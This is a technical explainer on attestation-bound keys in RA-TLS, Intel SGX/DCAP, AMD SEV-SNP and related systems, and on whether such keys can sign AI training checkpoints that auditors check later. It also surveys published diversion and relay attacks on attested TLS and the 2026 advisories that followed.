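# Attestation-bound keys in RA-TLS, AWS Nitro Enclaves, Apple Private Cloud Compute and Confidential Containers, and what they teach about signing training checkpoints

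## What it means to bind a key to an attested environment

An attestation-bound key is a cryptographic key pair whose public half appears in a hardware-signed statement about the software that holds the private half. Anyone who checks the statement can learn which program controls the key without trusting the machine's operator. Several deployed systems use such keys. Intel's RA-TLS attaches the statement to the certificate of an encrypted connection. AWS Nitro Enclaves use the statement to obtain decrypted data from Amazon's key service, Apple's Private Cloud Compute uses it to protect AI requests from Apple devices, and the open-source project Confidential Containers uses it to release secrets to software on other people's servers. Such keys could also sign an AI model's checkpoints, which are copies of its weights and training state saved at intervals during training.

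### The isolated environment and its evidence

On an ordinary cloud server, the operator can read everything, because the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine among several virtual ones, has full access to the memory of each. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the hardware or the hypervisor isolates from the machine's operator. In Intel's SGX and Amazon's Nitro, it is usually called an "enclave". *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes AMD's version, which protects a whole virtual machine (the "guest"). The chip encrypts the guest's memory with a key that the hypervisor never holds, and it detects tampering. The hypervisor can still withhold resources from the guest or shut it down, and the guest's owner still has to trust AMD, AMD's firmware and whoever physically possesses the running machine.

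Isolation alone does not help a remote party who cannot tell what is running inside. The platform therefore computes a measurement: a hash, or short fixed-length fingerprint, of the code and configuration that it loads. On SEV-SNP a separate processor on the chip builds the measurement page by page. Starting from the current value d, it computes for each page of initial memory

d′ = SHA-384(d, hash of the page, address, page type, permissions)

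so that one changed byte, or the same pages in a different order, gives a different final value. Measurement stops at launch. Disks that the guest mounts later and code that it downloads fall outside it, unless the measured code checks them itself. For a training job, which reads far more data than it boots with, that is a large exception.

The platform uses its attestation key to sign the measurement, along with facts such as its firmware version. The result is attestation evidence, which Intel calls a quote, Amazon an attestation document and Apple an attestation bundle. AMD chips derive the attestation key from the firmware version and secrets fused into the silicon at the factory, and a chain of certificates connects the key to AMD's root key. The code inside the TEE can fill one field of the evidence, the report data, with whatever it chooses. On SEV-SNP this field holds 64 bytes, so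 to commit to something longer, the code puts a hash there.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, distinguishes two roles on the receiving side. A verifier checks the evidence against known-good measurements and the manufacturer's assurances about its hardware. A relying party acts on the outcome, for example by sending confidential data. One program can perform both roles. If they are separate, the verifier may give the attested machine a signed result to present to relying parties.

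### The construction and its checks

Binding a key takes four steps.

1. Code inside the TEE generates a key pair (sk, pk) and keeps the private key sk in protected memory.
2. The code computes r = H(pk), a hash of the public key, and gives r to the platform as report data. Where the field is large enough, it can hold pk itself.
3. The platform signs the measurement μ and the field r together, under its attestation key: E = Sign(μ, r, platform facts).
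4. The code hands out pk, the evidence E and the certificates for the attestation key.

The binding depends on one signature covering both μ and r. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (Knauth, Steiner and colleagues, 2018) describes this for SGX, with an enclave that makes a new key pair each time it starts. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026), a design for parties who distrust each other, expresses the same idea as ρ = Attest(μ, H(pk), n), where n is a one-time number used to show that the evidence is recent.

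The relying party, or a verifier on its behalf, then makes four checks:

1. The certificates lead from the attestation key to the manufacturer's root key, and the manufacturer has revoked none of them. The checker should hold its own copy of the root, because an attacker on the network could substitute a false one.
2. The signature on E is valid under the attestation key.
3. The measurement μ equals an expected value. Here the checker also rejects debug mode and firmware with known holes.
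4. The hash of pk equals r.

Without the first two checks, anyone could forge the evidence on a laptop. Without the third, the relying party would accept any program running on a genuine chip. The fourth is the easiest to forget, and without it the relying party could accept genuine evidence about one key as evidence about an unrelated key. Once all four pass, the relying party treats a signature that verifies under pk as made by the program with measurement μ.

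Asad and colleagues point out that the checker can compute the expected value in the third check only if the software builds to identical bytes every time; a timestamp inside a binary or an unpinned dependency changes the result. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of the evidence depends partly on how current the list of approved measurements is. Someone has to maintain that list and keep it for checking old measurements.

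### What the evidence leaves open about the private key

If all four checks pass on an SEV-SNP machine, the relying party knows that a genuine AMD chip, at a specific firmware version, launched specific bytes, and that the guest supplied a specific string as report data. It has learned nothing about a private key from these checks.

The firmware copies the guest's string into the signed report without interpreting it. As *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) observes, valid evidence therefore authenticates the string. It does not establish how random the key was, how the program generated it, or whether anyone else holds the private key. A program could accept a key pair from the machine's operator, hash the public key and obtain valid evidence. A program that generates its key properly but then writes the private key to a log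 file could also obtain valid evidence.

A secure element, a small tamper-resistant chip for keys, can give a stronger guarantee by generating the key pair itself and attesting that it did. *CA-less Mutual Co-Signing of Documents over a Unidirectional Visual Channel* (2026) defines this guarantee as a game in which the attacker outputs a public key, a challenge and an attestation that passes verification. The attacker wins if no genuine secure element generated the key, if the verifier did not issue the challenge, or if the attestation does not bind the challenge to the key. A sound scheme makes winning infeasible. A TEE's report data gives the equivalent guarantee only if we also assume that any program with measurement μ generates sk inside the TEE and never lets it out.

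The only way to establish that premise is to read the program. Knauth and colleagues accept this, and offer source inspection as the reason to believe that the key never intentionally leaves the enclave, though a bug can still leak it. For closed-source software, the premise reduces to trust in the vendor. Asad and colleagues describe a worse case, in which an attacker who exploits the guest before it requests its evidence can make it commit to a key the attacker controls, and all four checks will still pass. A later exploit does not show up in evidence the platform has already signed. The amount of code that shares the TEE with the key therefore matters a good deal, because an auditor could plausibly check a signing program of a few hundred lines but not a full training framework.

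Reading the code is not enough to establish that sk is secret, because an attacker who can guess the random-number generator's output can recompute sk. Ordinary operating systems gather randomness from disks, networks and interrupt timings, but in a confidential virtual machine a hostile host can observe or alter nearly all of these. Donenfeld (2024), in *x86/coco*, a change to the Linux kernel, concluded that the processor's own random-number instruction, RDRAND, is the only source left. The patched kernel draws 256 bits from RDRAND at boot and halts if that fails. If the measurement covers the kernel, a checker can find out whether this safeguard was present.

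The safeguard assumes that the processor reports its failures. In October 2025 AMD disclosed that on its Zen 5 processors the related instruction RDSEED could return zero too often while signalling success. The fault affected the 16-bit and 32-bit forms but not the 64-bit form. Sardar and colleagues cite it as proof that randomness can fail below the level any protocol can detect, but they say it does not show a break of any particular system, which seems right. If a key signs things people will check years later, though, such a flaw matters even if it comes to light long after signing, as long as that happens before the check.

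All of this also assumes that the attestation key has stayed secret. An attacker who extracts it can sign evidence for any measurement and any public key, and researchers have done so on real hardware.

### Nonces and timestamps

Evidence is a file that anyone can copy, so an attacker can replay old evidence for a machine whose state has since changed. Timestamps and nonces are the usual ways to establish freshness, the assurance that evidence is not being replayed.

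To put a timestamp in the evidence, the signer needs a clock it can trust. Birkholz and colleagues note that many TEEs have only an outside clock, controlled by the party the TEE is supposed to exclude. Knauth and colleagues instead used a timestamp from Intel's online verification service, which at that time signed a report on each quote. They expected servers to fetch a new quote perhaps once a day, and let clients decide the maximum age they would accept.

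A nonce is an unpredictable number that the checker sends and the TEE includes in its report data. If the same number comes back under the platform's signature, the platform must have signed after the checker chose it. The nonce has to come from outside the machine because, as Sardar (2026) explains in *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS*, a machine that picks its own can prepare evidence while it is in a good state and release it later. Birkholz and colleagues describe a third approach, in which a separate service periodically sends all parties the same new identifier, so checkers don't need to keep a record of their own nonces.

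Nonces have limits that hardly matter on a live connection but matter a great deal in an archive. A nonce dates the signature but doesn't update the measurement, which SEV-SNP fixes at launch, so evidence signed in the sixth week of a training run still contains that original measurement. A nonce also proves freshness only to the party that chose it, because someone who later finds it in a file can't tell when it was chosen or whether the machine's operator chose it. Finally, many systems hash the nonce and the key together. For example, Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* defines the report data in Contrast, a product for running confidential containers, as a digest of the relying party's nonce and the machine's public key. Anyone who wants to repeat the fourth check later therefore needs someone to have saved the original nonce.

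### Channels, secrets and files

A relying party's requirements for a bound key and the damage from a leak both depend on what the key is used for.

Knauth and colleagues intended the key to be used for opening a channel. The client checks the evidence while connecting and then talks to the enclave through TLS, the standard protocol for encrypted connections. The key need not outlive the enclave, and they did not intend to store it across restarts. If the key exchange gives each session a new secret, a thief who later steals the server's key cannot decrypt recorded traffic. The thief can only impersonate the server, and only for as long as clients accept the old evidence.

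A bound key can also be used to send secrets to a TEE. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a scheme for running safety benchmarks on a model without exposing it. The TEE generates an encryption key pair and publishes evidence that contains the public key. The model's developer verifies the evidence and encrypts the model to that key. The developer can't undo this after sending the ciphertext. If the private key leaks later, anyone who recorded the ciphertext can decrypt the model.

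The third job is signing a file. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) has a TEE create a signing key in memory, attest it once, and then use it to sign hashes of model weights, inputs and outputs. Signing with an ordinary key takes much less work than getting fresh evidence from the hardware, so the TEE doesn't attest each signature separately. Some systems use one key for more than one job. In *Enabling Extended SGX Enclaves inside Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026), a key service encrypts secrets to the bound key and afterwards accepts every report that the same key signs.

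A file can be signed without a bound key. In *Attestable Audits*, the program compresses a model inside the TEE, then puts the hashes of the original and compressed versions directly into new evidence. This doesn't use a private key of the program's own, so there is none to leak. Each statement requires a call to the hardware, which is a heavy load for a service that answers thousands of queries but probably trivial for a training run that saves a file every few hours.

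Signing files differs from the other two jobs because the signatures carry no date, whereas a client on a live connection knows what time it is. A signature made with a stolen key looks exactly like one the enclave made before the theft, so a leak casts doubt on everything the key ever signed.

### A signature that outlives the machine

In the checkpoint case, a program in a TEE holds a bound key during a training run. At intervals it computes the hash h of a checkpoint and the signature σ = Sign(h) under sk, then stores h, σ, pk, the evidence and the certificates. We assume that h is the correct hash of the correct file; hashing many terabytes spread over thousands of processors is a separate problem. Months or years later, after the operator has wiped or scrapped the machine, an auditor, a regulator or a buyer of the model wants to know whether the program with measurement μ signed that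 checkpoint.

An auditor who arrives two years late can still run the four checks and verify σ under pk, because these calculations need only stored files. But the auditor can no longer query the machine. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, the verifier compares the nonce in each signature with one that the verifier issued for the session, and this auditor issued none. Certificates may also have expired, and the source code behind μ may no longer build.

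The most serious difficulty is forgery after the fact. Suppose an attacker extracts the attestation key of an old processor in 2028. The attacker generates a new key pair on a laptop and uses the extracted key to sign evidence that binds the new public key to the approved measurement. The attacker then signs the hash of any file with the new private key, claiming that the signature dates from 2026. All five calculations succeed. To reject the forgery, the auditor needs something outside the evidence that establishes when pk or σ first existed.

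## Intel SGX: RA-TLS certificates

RA-TLS (remote attestation TLS) places SGX evidence inside the certificate that a server presents when a client opens an encrypted connection. Knauth and colleagues at Intel Labs published the design in January 2018, and several current frameworks still follow it. They designed it for live connections, but the certificate can also be saved as a file. The original version contained a date signed by Intel, which is close to what an auditor who checks the evidence later needs.

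### A shared secret without a channel

SGX, which Intel introduced in 2015, identifies an enclave by two hashes. MRENCLAVE is a hash of the enclave's code and initial data. MRSIGNER is a hash of the public key of the developer who signed it, so a client that checks only MRSIGNER accepts every enclave that developer has signed, including old versions with known bugs.

The processor first puts both hashes, the platform's security version and the report data into a structure called an SGX report, which only another enclave on the same machine can check. Intel's quoting enclave checks the report and signs it with the attestation key, and the signed version is the quote. In 2018 the recipient of a quote typically forwarded it to the Intel Attestation Service, which checked the signature and returned a signed result.

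Intel's development kit already combined attestation with a key exchange, a modified version of the Sigma protocol. The client sent a nonce. The enclave prepared a temporary public key and a response to the nonce, and put a hash of the two in the quote's report data. The client had Intel check the quote, and both sides derived the same secret.

The developer still had to turn the shared secret into an encrypted channel, either by inventing a protocol or by running a second handshake on top of the first. Knauth and colleagues considered the second handshake wasteful. They were also wary of custom protocols, since researchers were still finding subtle flaws in TLS after more than twenty years of public scrutiny. Attestation and TLS also had to share a key. If a developer simply ran them side by side, an attacker in the middle could pass along an honest machine's evidence while keeping the encrypted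 connection for himself.

### Building the certificate

A TLS server normally identifies itself with an X.509 certificate, a file in a standard format in which a certificate authority (CA) vouches that a public key belongs to a domain name. The format allows extra fields, called extensions, each labelled with a numeric identifier. RA-TLS uses these fields to transport the evidence. The enclave first binds a new key pair in the way already described, with the SHA-256 hash of the public key as report data, and obtains a quote. Two steps follow:

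1. The server sends the quote to Intel's service. Intel returns a verification report, which contains the verdict, a copy of the enclave's data and a time stamp, along with Intel's signature on it.
2. The server creates a certificate for its public key and signs it with the matching private key. Four custom extensions hold the verification report, Intel's signature, the certificate of the key that made this signature, and the CA certificate above that one.

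The client relies on Intel's signature on the verification report. The server's signature on its own certificate adds no trust, since anyone can sign a certificate for themselves. Only the server contacts Intel, and once it has the report, anyone can use it to check the link between the public key and the enclave.

Common TLS libraries already let an application supply its own function for validating certificates. Knauth and colleagues put the additional checks in that function, so the libraries needed no changes. Every TLS library would have needed modification if they had instead defined a new TLS message for the evidence. They demonstrated the method with wolfSSL, OpenSSL and mbedTLS. On the server, one function call returns the key and the finished certificate.

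### The client's four checks

The client runs the general bound-key checks on Intel's signed report in this order and drops the connection if any check fails.

1. It verifies Intel's report-signing certificate against the CA certificate, which it must already trust. This check alone would reveal nothing about the server. The signing certificate is public, so an attacker can attach the real one to an invented report.
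2. It verifies the signature on the verification report with the key in the signing certificate. A client that did nothing else would accept a report that an attacker had signed under a home-made certificate.
3. It hashes the server's public key and compares the result with the report data.
4. It compares MRENCLAVE and MRSIGNER with the values it expects. Without a valid signature from Intel, this comparison and the one before it are worthless, because an attacker can write any values into an invented report.

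An attacker who copies a server's entire certificate would pass all four checks. TLS stops this because the server also has to use the private key during the handshake, and the attacker doesn't have it. An archive has no handshake, so the signature on the checkpoint has to show that the signer held the private key, and the auditor must verify that signature under the public key in the certificate.

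The client also has to read the verdict in Intel's verification report, a step the list leaves implicit. The report could confirm or deny a quote, and a valid signature shows only that Intel issued the report.

In the paper's sample client, the library's validation function checks the evidence, and the application compares MRENCLAVE after the handshake. This split is reasonable because the expected value depends on which program the application is meant to connect to, but it makes the comparison easy to leave out. Intel's later sample for attested TLS has the same split. In *How to extract enclave idendity from the RA-TLS certificate*, a developer, szymek156, asked Intel how to make the comparison and whether the kit had a function for it. A client that skips the comparison has an encrypted connection to some enclave on genuine Intel hardware, but an attacker could have written the program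 running in it.

### Daily quotes and short-lived keys

Unlike the Sigma protocol, RA-TLS does not include a client's nonce in the quote, because the server obtains the quote before the client connects. TLS already protects the messages of each connection against replay. To protect the attestation evidence against replay, Knauth and colleagues rely on Intel's time stamp and the daily renewal mentioned earlier.

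Reusing a report means that clients may learn of a revocation late. If Intel revokes a compromised platform at noon, the server can't get another valid report, but clients that tolerate day-old reports will accept the one from that morning until the next morning. For a web service, avoiding a quote request on every connection is probably worth this delay.

The enclave makes a new key at each start and may also replace it periodically while running, with a new quote each time. If a server must keep the same key after a restart, the enclave can instead seal the key by encrypting it so that only an enclave with the right identity can decrypt it. The encrypted key is then stored on disk. Knauth and colleagues mention sealing only as an option.

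The choice between fresh and sealed keys is less obvious for a training run that lasts months. Fresh keys limit what a thief can sign, because each one disappears from memory when its enclave stops. But a run with forty restarts would then have at least forty public keys, and the auditor would need evidence for each. A sealed key would need only one set of evidence, but an encrypted copy of it would remain on the operator's disk, possibly long after the run.

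### Names, size and a single service

No CA signs an RA-TLS certificate, so an ordinary browser rejects it and no third party vouches for the server's domain name. The client learns which program holds the key but not who runs it, and if the program is public, anyone with an SGX machine can run a copy that passes all four checks. Knauth and colleagues suggest that a CA could sign the extended certificate, perhaps through ACME, the protocol that automates certificate requests. The server could also hold an intermediate CA key, which it would then have to guard. A valid checkpoint signature likewise identifies the signing program, but the auditor needs some other record to connect the key to a particular company's training run.

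Certificate size is a smaller problem. A typical web certificate in a 2017 scan of the internet was about 1,100 bytes, while an RA-TLS certificate was about 6,200. The difference matters for servers that open many short connections, though clients that resume earlier sessions don't need to download the certificate again. A few kilobytes of evidence are negligible next to a checkpoint of several terabytes, so size is no reason to leave any of it out of an archive.

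The dependence on Intel's online service was the most serious limit. A server that could not reach Intel could not get valid evidence at startup or renew it later. Intel had also designed the service for companies whose servers check the consumer devices that connect to them. Quotes used a scheme called Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), which kept the verifier from tracking a device across attestations, and anyone who wanted to verify a quote had to register with Intel first. This design did not suit a data center that wants to prove something to strangers, and Knauth and colleagues wrote that such settings needed a way to verify quotes without registering with a central service.

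### Verification without Intel's service

Intel's replacement is Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP). Intel's DCAP orientation guide gives the reasons for it: some data centers have no internet access while running, some organizations don't want an outsider making their trust decisions, and peer-to-peer systems work badly with a single point of verification. With DCAP, the relying party checks the quote itself or has any verifier it chooses do so.

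Gramine is an open-source system for running ordinary Linux programs in SGX enclaves. According to its documentation, *Attestation and Secret Provisioning*, the quoting enclave generates its own attestation key. A second Intel enclave signs that key with the platform's provisioning certification key (PCK), and Intel issues a certificate for the PCK. A verifier can therefore follow ordinary signatures from the quote to the attestation key, the PCK, and then Intel's root. Intel still runs an online service, but it distributes certificates and lists that anyone can cache, and it does not receive the individual quotes.

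A later revision of Knauth and colleagues' paper lists what an RA-TLS certificate should contain under this scheme. "TCB" in the table stands for trusted computing base, the hardware and firmware on which the enclave's security depends.

| Item in the certificate | What the client gets from it |
|---|---|
| Quote | The enclave's measurements and report data, signed with the attestation key |
| PCK certificate | Assurance that a genuine SGX platform produced the quote |
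| PCK signing chain | The link from the PCK certificate to Intel's root |
| TCB info | Data for judging whether the platform has its security updates |
| TCB signing chain | The link from the TCB info to Intel's root |
| Revocation lists | The keys that Intel no longer trusts |
| Quoting enclave identity | The measurement and version that Intel's quoting enclave should have |

The certificate grows to at least 11,000 bytes, ten times the size of an ordinary one. The sample code in the first version of the paper reserved 8,192 bytes, which would no longer be enough. Fast compression cuts the size by about half, and clients can separately fetch and cache the parts that seldom change.

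The client now verifies the signatures from the quote up to Intel's root, checks that Intel has revoked none of the keys and that the quoting enclave is genuine and current, and evaluates the state of the platform. It compares the key hash and measurements as before.

The server being verified supplies the revocation lists, so an attacker who has broken a platform can attach lists that Intel published before revoking it. Knauth and colleagues recommend that clients download the lists themselves if this attack is a concern. A client with a reliable clock can at least check whether a list has expired, but a verifier running in an enclave cannot, because it has no trusted clock.

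DCAP also removed a time stamp that an archive could have used. The old verification report contained the hash of the server's public key and a time stamp, both under Intel's signature. Anyone who kept such a report from 2019 can show that the key existed in 2019, and a thief who extracted an attestation key in 2024 could not have obtained a backdated report from Intel's service. A DCAP quote contains no date. The revocation lists and TCB info have validity periods, but these periods show only when Intel published the data, and nothing ties that data to a particular quote. An attacker who has saved the 2026 lists and extracts an attestation key in 2028 can therefore forge a certificate that appears to come from 2026. The old time stamp dated only the key, not the files signed with it, but it made backdating much harder, and a DCAP archive has to get its dates from another source.

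### Support in 2026

Intel shut down the old attestation service on April 2, 2025. Its newer server chips already could not use the service. According to Intel, third-generation Xeon Scalable processors support only the kind of quote that DCAP verifies. Anyone who saved a verification report before the shutdown can still check it if they also kept Intel's certificates. A quote meant for the old service can no longer be verified if nobody submitted it in time. Anyone archiving evidence should probably store the verifier's inputs along with the quote.

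Gramine (2025) then dropped EPID in version 1.9, released in June 2025, along with its RA-TLS package for EPID. Intel (2026) removed EPID from version 2.28 of its SGX software for Linux. It still maintains that software, and released version 2.29 on April 30, 2026, with support for the newest Ubuntu. On Windows, Intel expects to stop updating its SGX and DCAP software by the end of 2026. Some old code is still available. For example, Apache's *Mutual Remote Attestation code sample* implements the 2018 paper and requires an access key for the discontinued service.

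DCAP verification depends on Intel interfaces and data that change over time. On Intel's forum, Scott_R_Intel announced in *Intel SGX PCS API versions 2 and 3* that two older interfaces to the certificate service would end on May 13, 2026, and told users to move to version 4. Verification results can also change as hardware ages. After a processor's servicing period ends, Intel adds special advisory codes to the processor's TCB info with its next major security update. A quote that verifies without warnings in 2026 might therefore produce them in 2030, even if nothing was wrong with the machine when it signed. An auditor would want the TCB info from the time of signing, to see what Intel knew then, and the current version, to see what Intel has disclosed since.

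### Frameworks that use the pattern

For some years each framework had its own certificate format, so a client written for one could not read another's evidence. The *interoperable-ra-tls* project, from the Confidential Computing Consortium's special interest group on attestation, defines a common format for Gramine, Open Enclave, Intel's development kit and the RATS-TLS library.

Gramine already produces the new format, and for now includes the old one in the same certificate. In the new format, the enclave writes a list of claims, including the hash of the public key, and the report data is a hash of the whole list. A client first recomputes the hash of the list, then compares the key with the claim inside it. The list can hold other claims covered by the same quote, so a training system could, for example, include an identifier for the run.

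Some of Gramine's settings would trouble an auditor. Unless the operator chooses other dates, every certificate is valid from January 1, 2001 to December 31, 2030. These dates don't show when the enclave made the certificate, and from 2031 an ordinary validity check will reject it as expired. Gramine also requires the client to set an explicit value for each of four measurements, including MRENCLAVE and MRSIGNER, but it accepts "any" for each. A client that uses "any" for all four cannot tell which program it is talking to. The other defaults are strict, and Gramine rejects debug enclaves and platforms that lack security updates unless someone deliberately permits them.

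Open Enclave, a development kit that Microsoft started, includes a tool that generates self-signed certificates for attestation over TLS. The documentation for *OEUTIL* warns against using its evidence generator in production. Developers were still updating Open Enclave's main code in March 2026. EGo's *Go attested TLS sample* applies the same idea to Go programs. The client checks the enclave's properties in a validation function much like the one from 2018.

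The pattern is also used outside SGX. Intel added support to its own RA-TLS library for TDX, its technology for isolating whole virtual machines. Cocoon's *RA-TLS (Remote Attestation over TLS)* describes a TDX version for a network that runs AI models in TEEs. Cocoon's certificate tool can embed a real quote, a fake one for testing, or none at all, and it writes the private key to a file. A relying party would have to read the rest of the software to learn whether that file ever leaves the virtual machine.

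### What the host passes to the enclave

An SGX enclave is usually a small part of a larger program, the rest of which runs outside the enclave under the control of the machine's operator. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) points out that SGX evidence does not cover this outer program. A malicious outer program can load the genuine enclave, then feed it altered inputs or call its functions in the wrong order, and the evidence will look the same.

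This could defeat the purpose of a checkpoint signer. A small enclave that accepts a hash from outside and signs it would be easy to audit, but it would sign any hash the operator gave it. The signature would prove that the approved program had signed the hash, but not that the hash came from a training run.

Sasaki and colleagues extend RA-TLS to cover the outer program. When the application calls the enclave, a trusted background process measures the application using a Trusted Platform Module, a separate security chip that also records what the machine loaded at boot. The enclave continues only if the measurements are acceptable, and it adds this evidence to the certificate for the remote verifier. To stop an attacker from using evidence from another machine, the enclave and a companion enclave beside the background process use a key that both can derive only on the same machine. Sasaki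 and colleagues checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program for proving properties of security protocols, and built a prototype on SGX.

The proof assumes that the firmware, the Linux kernel and the background process are sound, so it doesn't cover attacks that exploit bugs in them. SGX was meant to remove the need to trust the kernel. Someone who signs checkpoints can either accept this larger set of trusted software or move the training code into the TEE with the signer. Both options leave the auditor with far more than a few hundred lines of code to read.

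### A proposed standard with different rules for keys

Knauth and colleagues avoided changing TLS itself, but the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is working on a standard that does so. *Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (2026), a draft from July, adds extensions through which the two sides exchange evidence and nonces. RA-TLS discards its keys at every restart, whereas the draft recommends, in the mode that relies on attestation alone, a key that persists inside the TEE so that a client can recognize the same server in a later session.

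The draft also forbids using that key for anything except TLS handshakes, so a server following it would need a separate bound key for checkpoints. A separate key is sensible anyway, because it can be kept away from the network-facing code and protected from weaknesses in attested connections, such as the relay attacks that Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* acknowledges in its own product.

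## Diversion and relay attacks on attested TLS

Attested TLS protocols, such as RA-TLS, combine a TLS connection with attestation evidence. In 2025 and 2026 researchers described two kinds of attack on these protocols. In a diversion attack, a connection meant for one machine reaches another that presents acceptable evidence. In a relay attack, the attacker presents genuine evidence from a TEE as if it belonged to the attacker's own connection. In both cases, the client's checks succeed and the client sends confidential data to the wrong endpoint.

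### Evidence before, during and after the handshake

In TLS 1.3, the current version, a connection normally starts like this:

1. The client sends a random number and a public value g^x, and keeps x secret.
2. The server replies with its own random number and a public value g^y. Both sides can now compute the shared secret g^xy, which an eavesdropper cannot. From the secret and these two messages they derive handshake keys, which encrypt the rest of the handshake.
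3. The server sends its certificate, signs the messages so far with the certificate's private key, and sends a closing message.
4. Both sides derive application keys, which protect the actual data, from g^xy and all the messages up to the server's closing message.

*Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* (Sardar, 2026) sorts attested TLS protocols by when the TEE signs its evidence. In the first group, which includes RA-TLS, the TEE signs before the handshake. In the second, the client sends a nonce in its first message, and the server obtains new evidence and returns it with the certificate. In the third, the two sides complete an ordinary handshake and then exchange evidence over the encrypted connection. The client must hold back its confidential data until it has checked that evidence.

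Muhammad Usama Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, led both formal analyses described below and argues for attestation after the handshake. His classification appears in an individual draft that the IETF has not endorsed.

### Diversion to another server

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyzes RA-TLS and an IETF draft that adds a client's nonce to the evidence. It uses ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. In the model, the attacker controls the network, and the client trusts the processor and the guest virtual machine but not the cloud provider.

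In ordinary TLS, a CA-signed certificate links the server's name to a long-term key. Both attested protocols replace this certificate with evidence that links a measurement to a temporary key. The client therefore learns what software is running, but not whose server it has reached. Server authentication can fail in two ways, which Sardar had reported to the IETF's TLS group in February 2025.

The first attack, diversion, does not require compromised hardware. An attacker redirects the client to another TEE that runs the same software, and every attestation check correctly succeeds. The harm depends on the program. If it keeps all data hidden from its operator, the other TEE's operator may gain little, but if it writes records to its operator's database, that operator receives the client's records. Knauth and colleagues had already acknowledged this limit of RA-TLS. According to the analysis,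 the nonce in the IETF draft does not help, because it does not identify whose machine produced the evidence.

The second way requires stealing the attestation key of one machine, which may be anywhere in the world. The attacker diverts the connection to that machine, runs any software on it, and uses the stolen key to sign the measurement that the client expects. The manufacturer could revoke the key, but the attacker has no reason to disclose the theft. One compromised processor therefore endangers every client that accepts that type of hardware.

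Sardar proposes fixing this by requiring both kinds of proof. The CA would sign a statement linking the server's name to its long-term key, the attestation key would sign one linking the measurement to the temporary key, and the client would check both. An attacker would then have to break into the intended server's machine, since any other machine would lack the long-term key. But the server's handshake signature proves possession of only one key, so TLS has no place for the second proof. It is also unclear who should give a virtual machine its long-term identity, and how to get the matching private key into a TEE without the cloud provider seeing it.

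Having a CA sign the RA-TLS certificate, as Knauth and colleagues suggested, solves only part of the problem, because the same private key then backs both the server's identity and the TEE's evidence. In *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare a dozen designs by what an attacker has to steal. They find that in RA-TLS with a CA, an attacker who steals that key can impersonate the named server and also use the TEE's evidence. If the two purposes had independent keys, the attacker would have to steal both.

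### Relay attacks on seven bindings

Sardar, Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet then studied evidence that the TEE signs during the handshake. The security conference ESORICS 2026 accepted their paper, and Sardar and colleagues describe its results in an IETF draft that they were still revising in September 2026. The paper's ProVerif model starts from a version of the protocol that already resists diversion. The attacker controls the network and can obtain the server's temporary TLS private key, but not the attestation key.

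They asked how firmly the evidence is tied to the client's connection, and set three goals. The evidence should correspond to the client's shared secret g^xy (level 1), to its handshake key (level 2), and to its application key (level 3). A protocol that reaches one level also reaches those below it. They tested seven choices of report data:

| Report data contains | Known use |
|---|---|
| The random number in the client's first TLS message | An earlier version of Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp |
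| A separate attestation nonce from the client | None listed |
| An "early exporter", computed from the client's first message | None listed |
| The server's public key | None listed |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | None listed |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Contrast, Cocos AI 0.8.2, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype, Meta's updated specification |
| Attestation nonce, early exporter and server's public key | An earlier version of the IETF draft |

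All seven allow relay attacks. According to Cocos AI, whose own product was among those analyzed, none of the implementations reached even level 1.

A nonce proves that some TEE answered this client's request, but not that the TEE is at the other end of the connection. The early exporter has a similar weakness, since the server has contributed nothing when the two sides compute it. With a public key, the server must prove that it holds the private half, but that private key only signs the handshake. Gu and colleagues explain that an attacker who has stolen it can choose a new g^y, sign the handshake and present the TEE's evidence. The client and the attacker then share the encryption keys, and the attacker can forward requests to the real service so that the answers look normal.

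The attack assumes that the attacker has stolen the key, which is a large assumption. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697* lists physical access or an advanced side-channel attack as the ways to obtain it. In Cocos AI's design, the TEE makes a new key for every connection after the client's nonce arrives, so an attacker has to extract the key during the handshake. An attacker who can read TEE memory that quickly could perhaps also read the client's data there.

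But a coding error might expose the key without exposing much else. Sardar and colleagues also mention poor randomness, for example in virtual machines whose random-number generator restarts from a copied or restored state. Cocos AI accepts the criticism that its attestation adds no protection once the TLS key leaks, and says that a layered defense should not depend on the single assumption that the key stays secret.

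The proposed repair reaches level 2 by adding a value that ties the evidence to the handshake and by changing the message that contains the server's signature. Sardar and colleagues think level 3 may be impossible during the handshake. The application keys depend on the server's closing message, which it sends after the evidence, so the keys don't exist yet when the TEE signs. It isn't obvious how much level 3 would add in practice. An attacker who doesn't know g^xy can't compute the application keys, so evidence firmly tied to g^xy should already stop the attacker from reading the data.

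### Advisories and repairs in 2026

The researchers told the first vendor about the relay attacks on October 7, 2025, and informed the IETF in January 2026. Cocos AI publicly acknowledged the problem on February 27. On March 26 it entered the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. SecuriTricks' *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) reproduces the entry, which covers Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX. Other advisories followed:

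| Date in 2026 | Product | Flaw | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 29 | Contrast | Relay attacks on attestation | 7.4 |
| August 16 | Cocos AI on TDX | The verifier could match evidence to the wrong session | 9.1 |
| August 16 | Cocos AI on SEV-SNP | The verifier could accept evidence with empty or missing report data | 9.1 |
| September 3 | Five components from Privasys, which makes software for TEEs | Nothing tied the evidence to the TLS session | 7.4 each |
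| September 6 | Privasys client library | Diversion attacks | 7.4 |
| September 6 | Privasys client library | The server's state could change after the check | 6.3 |

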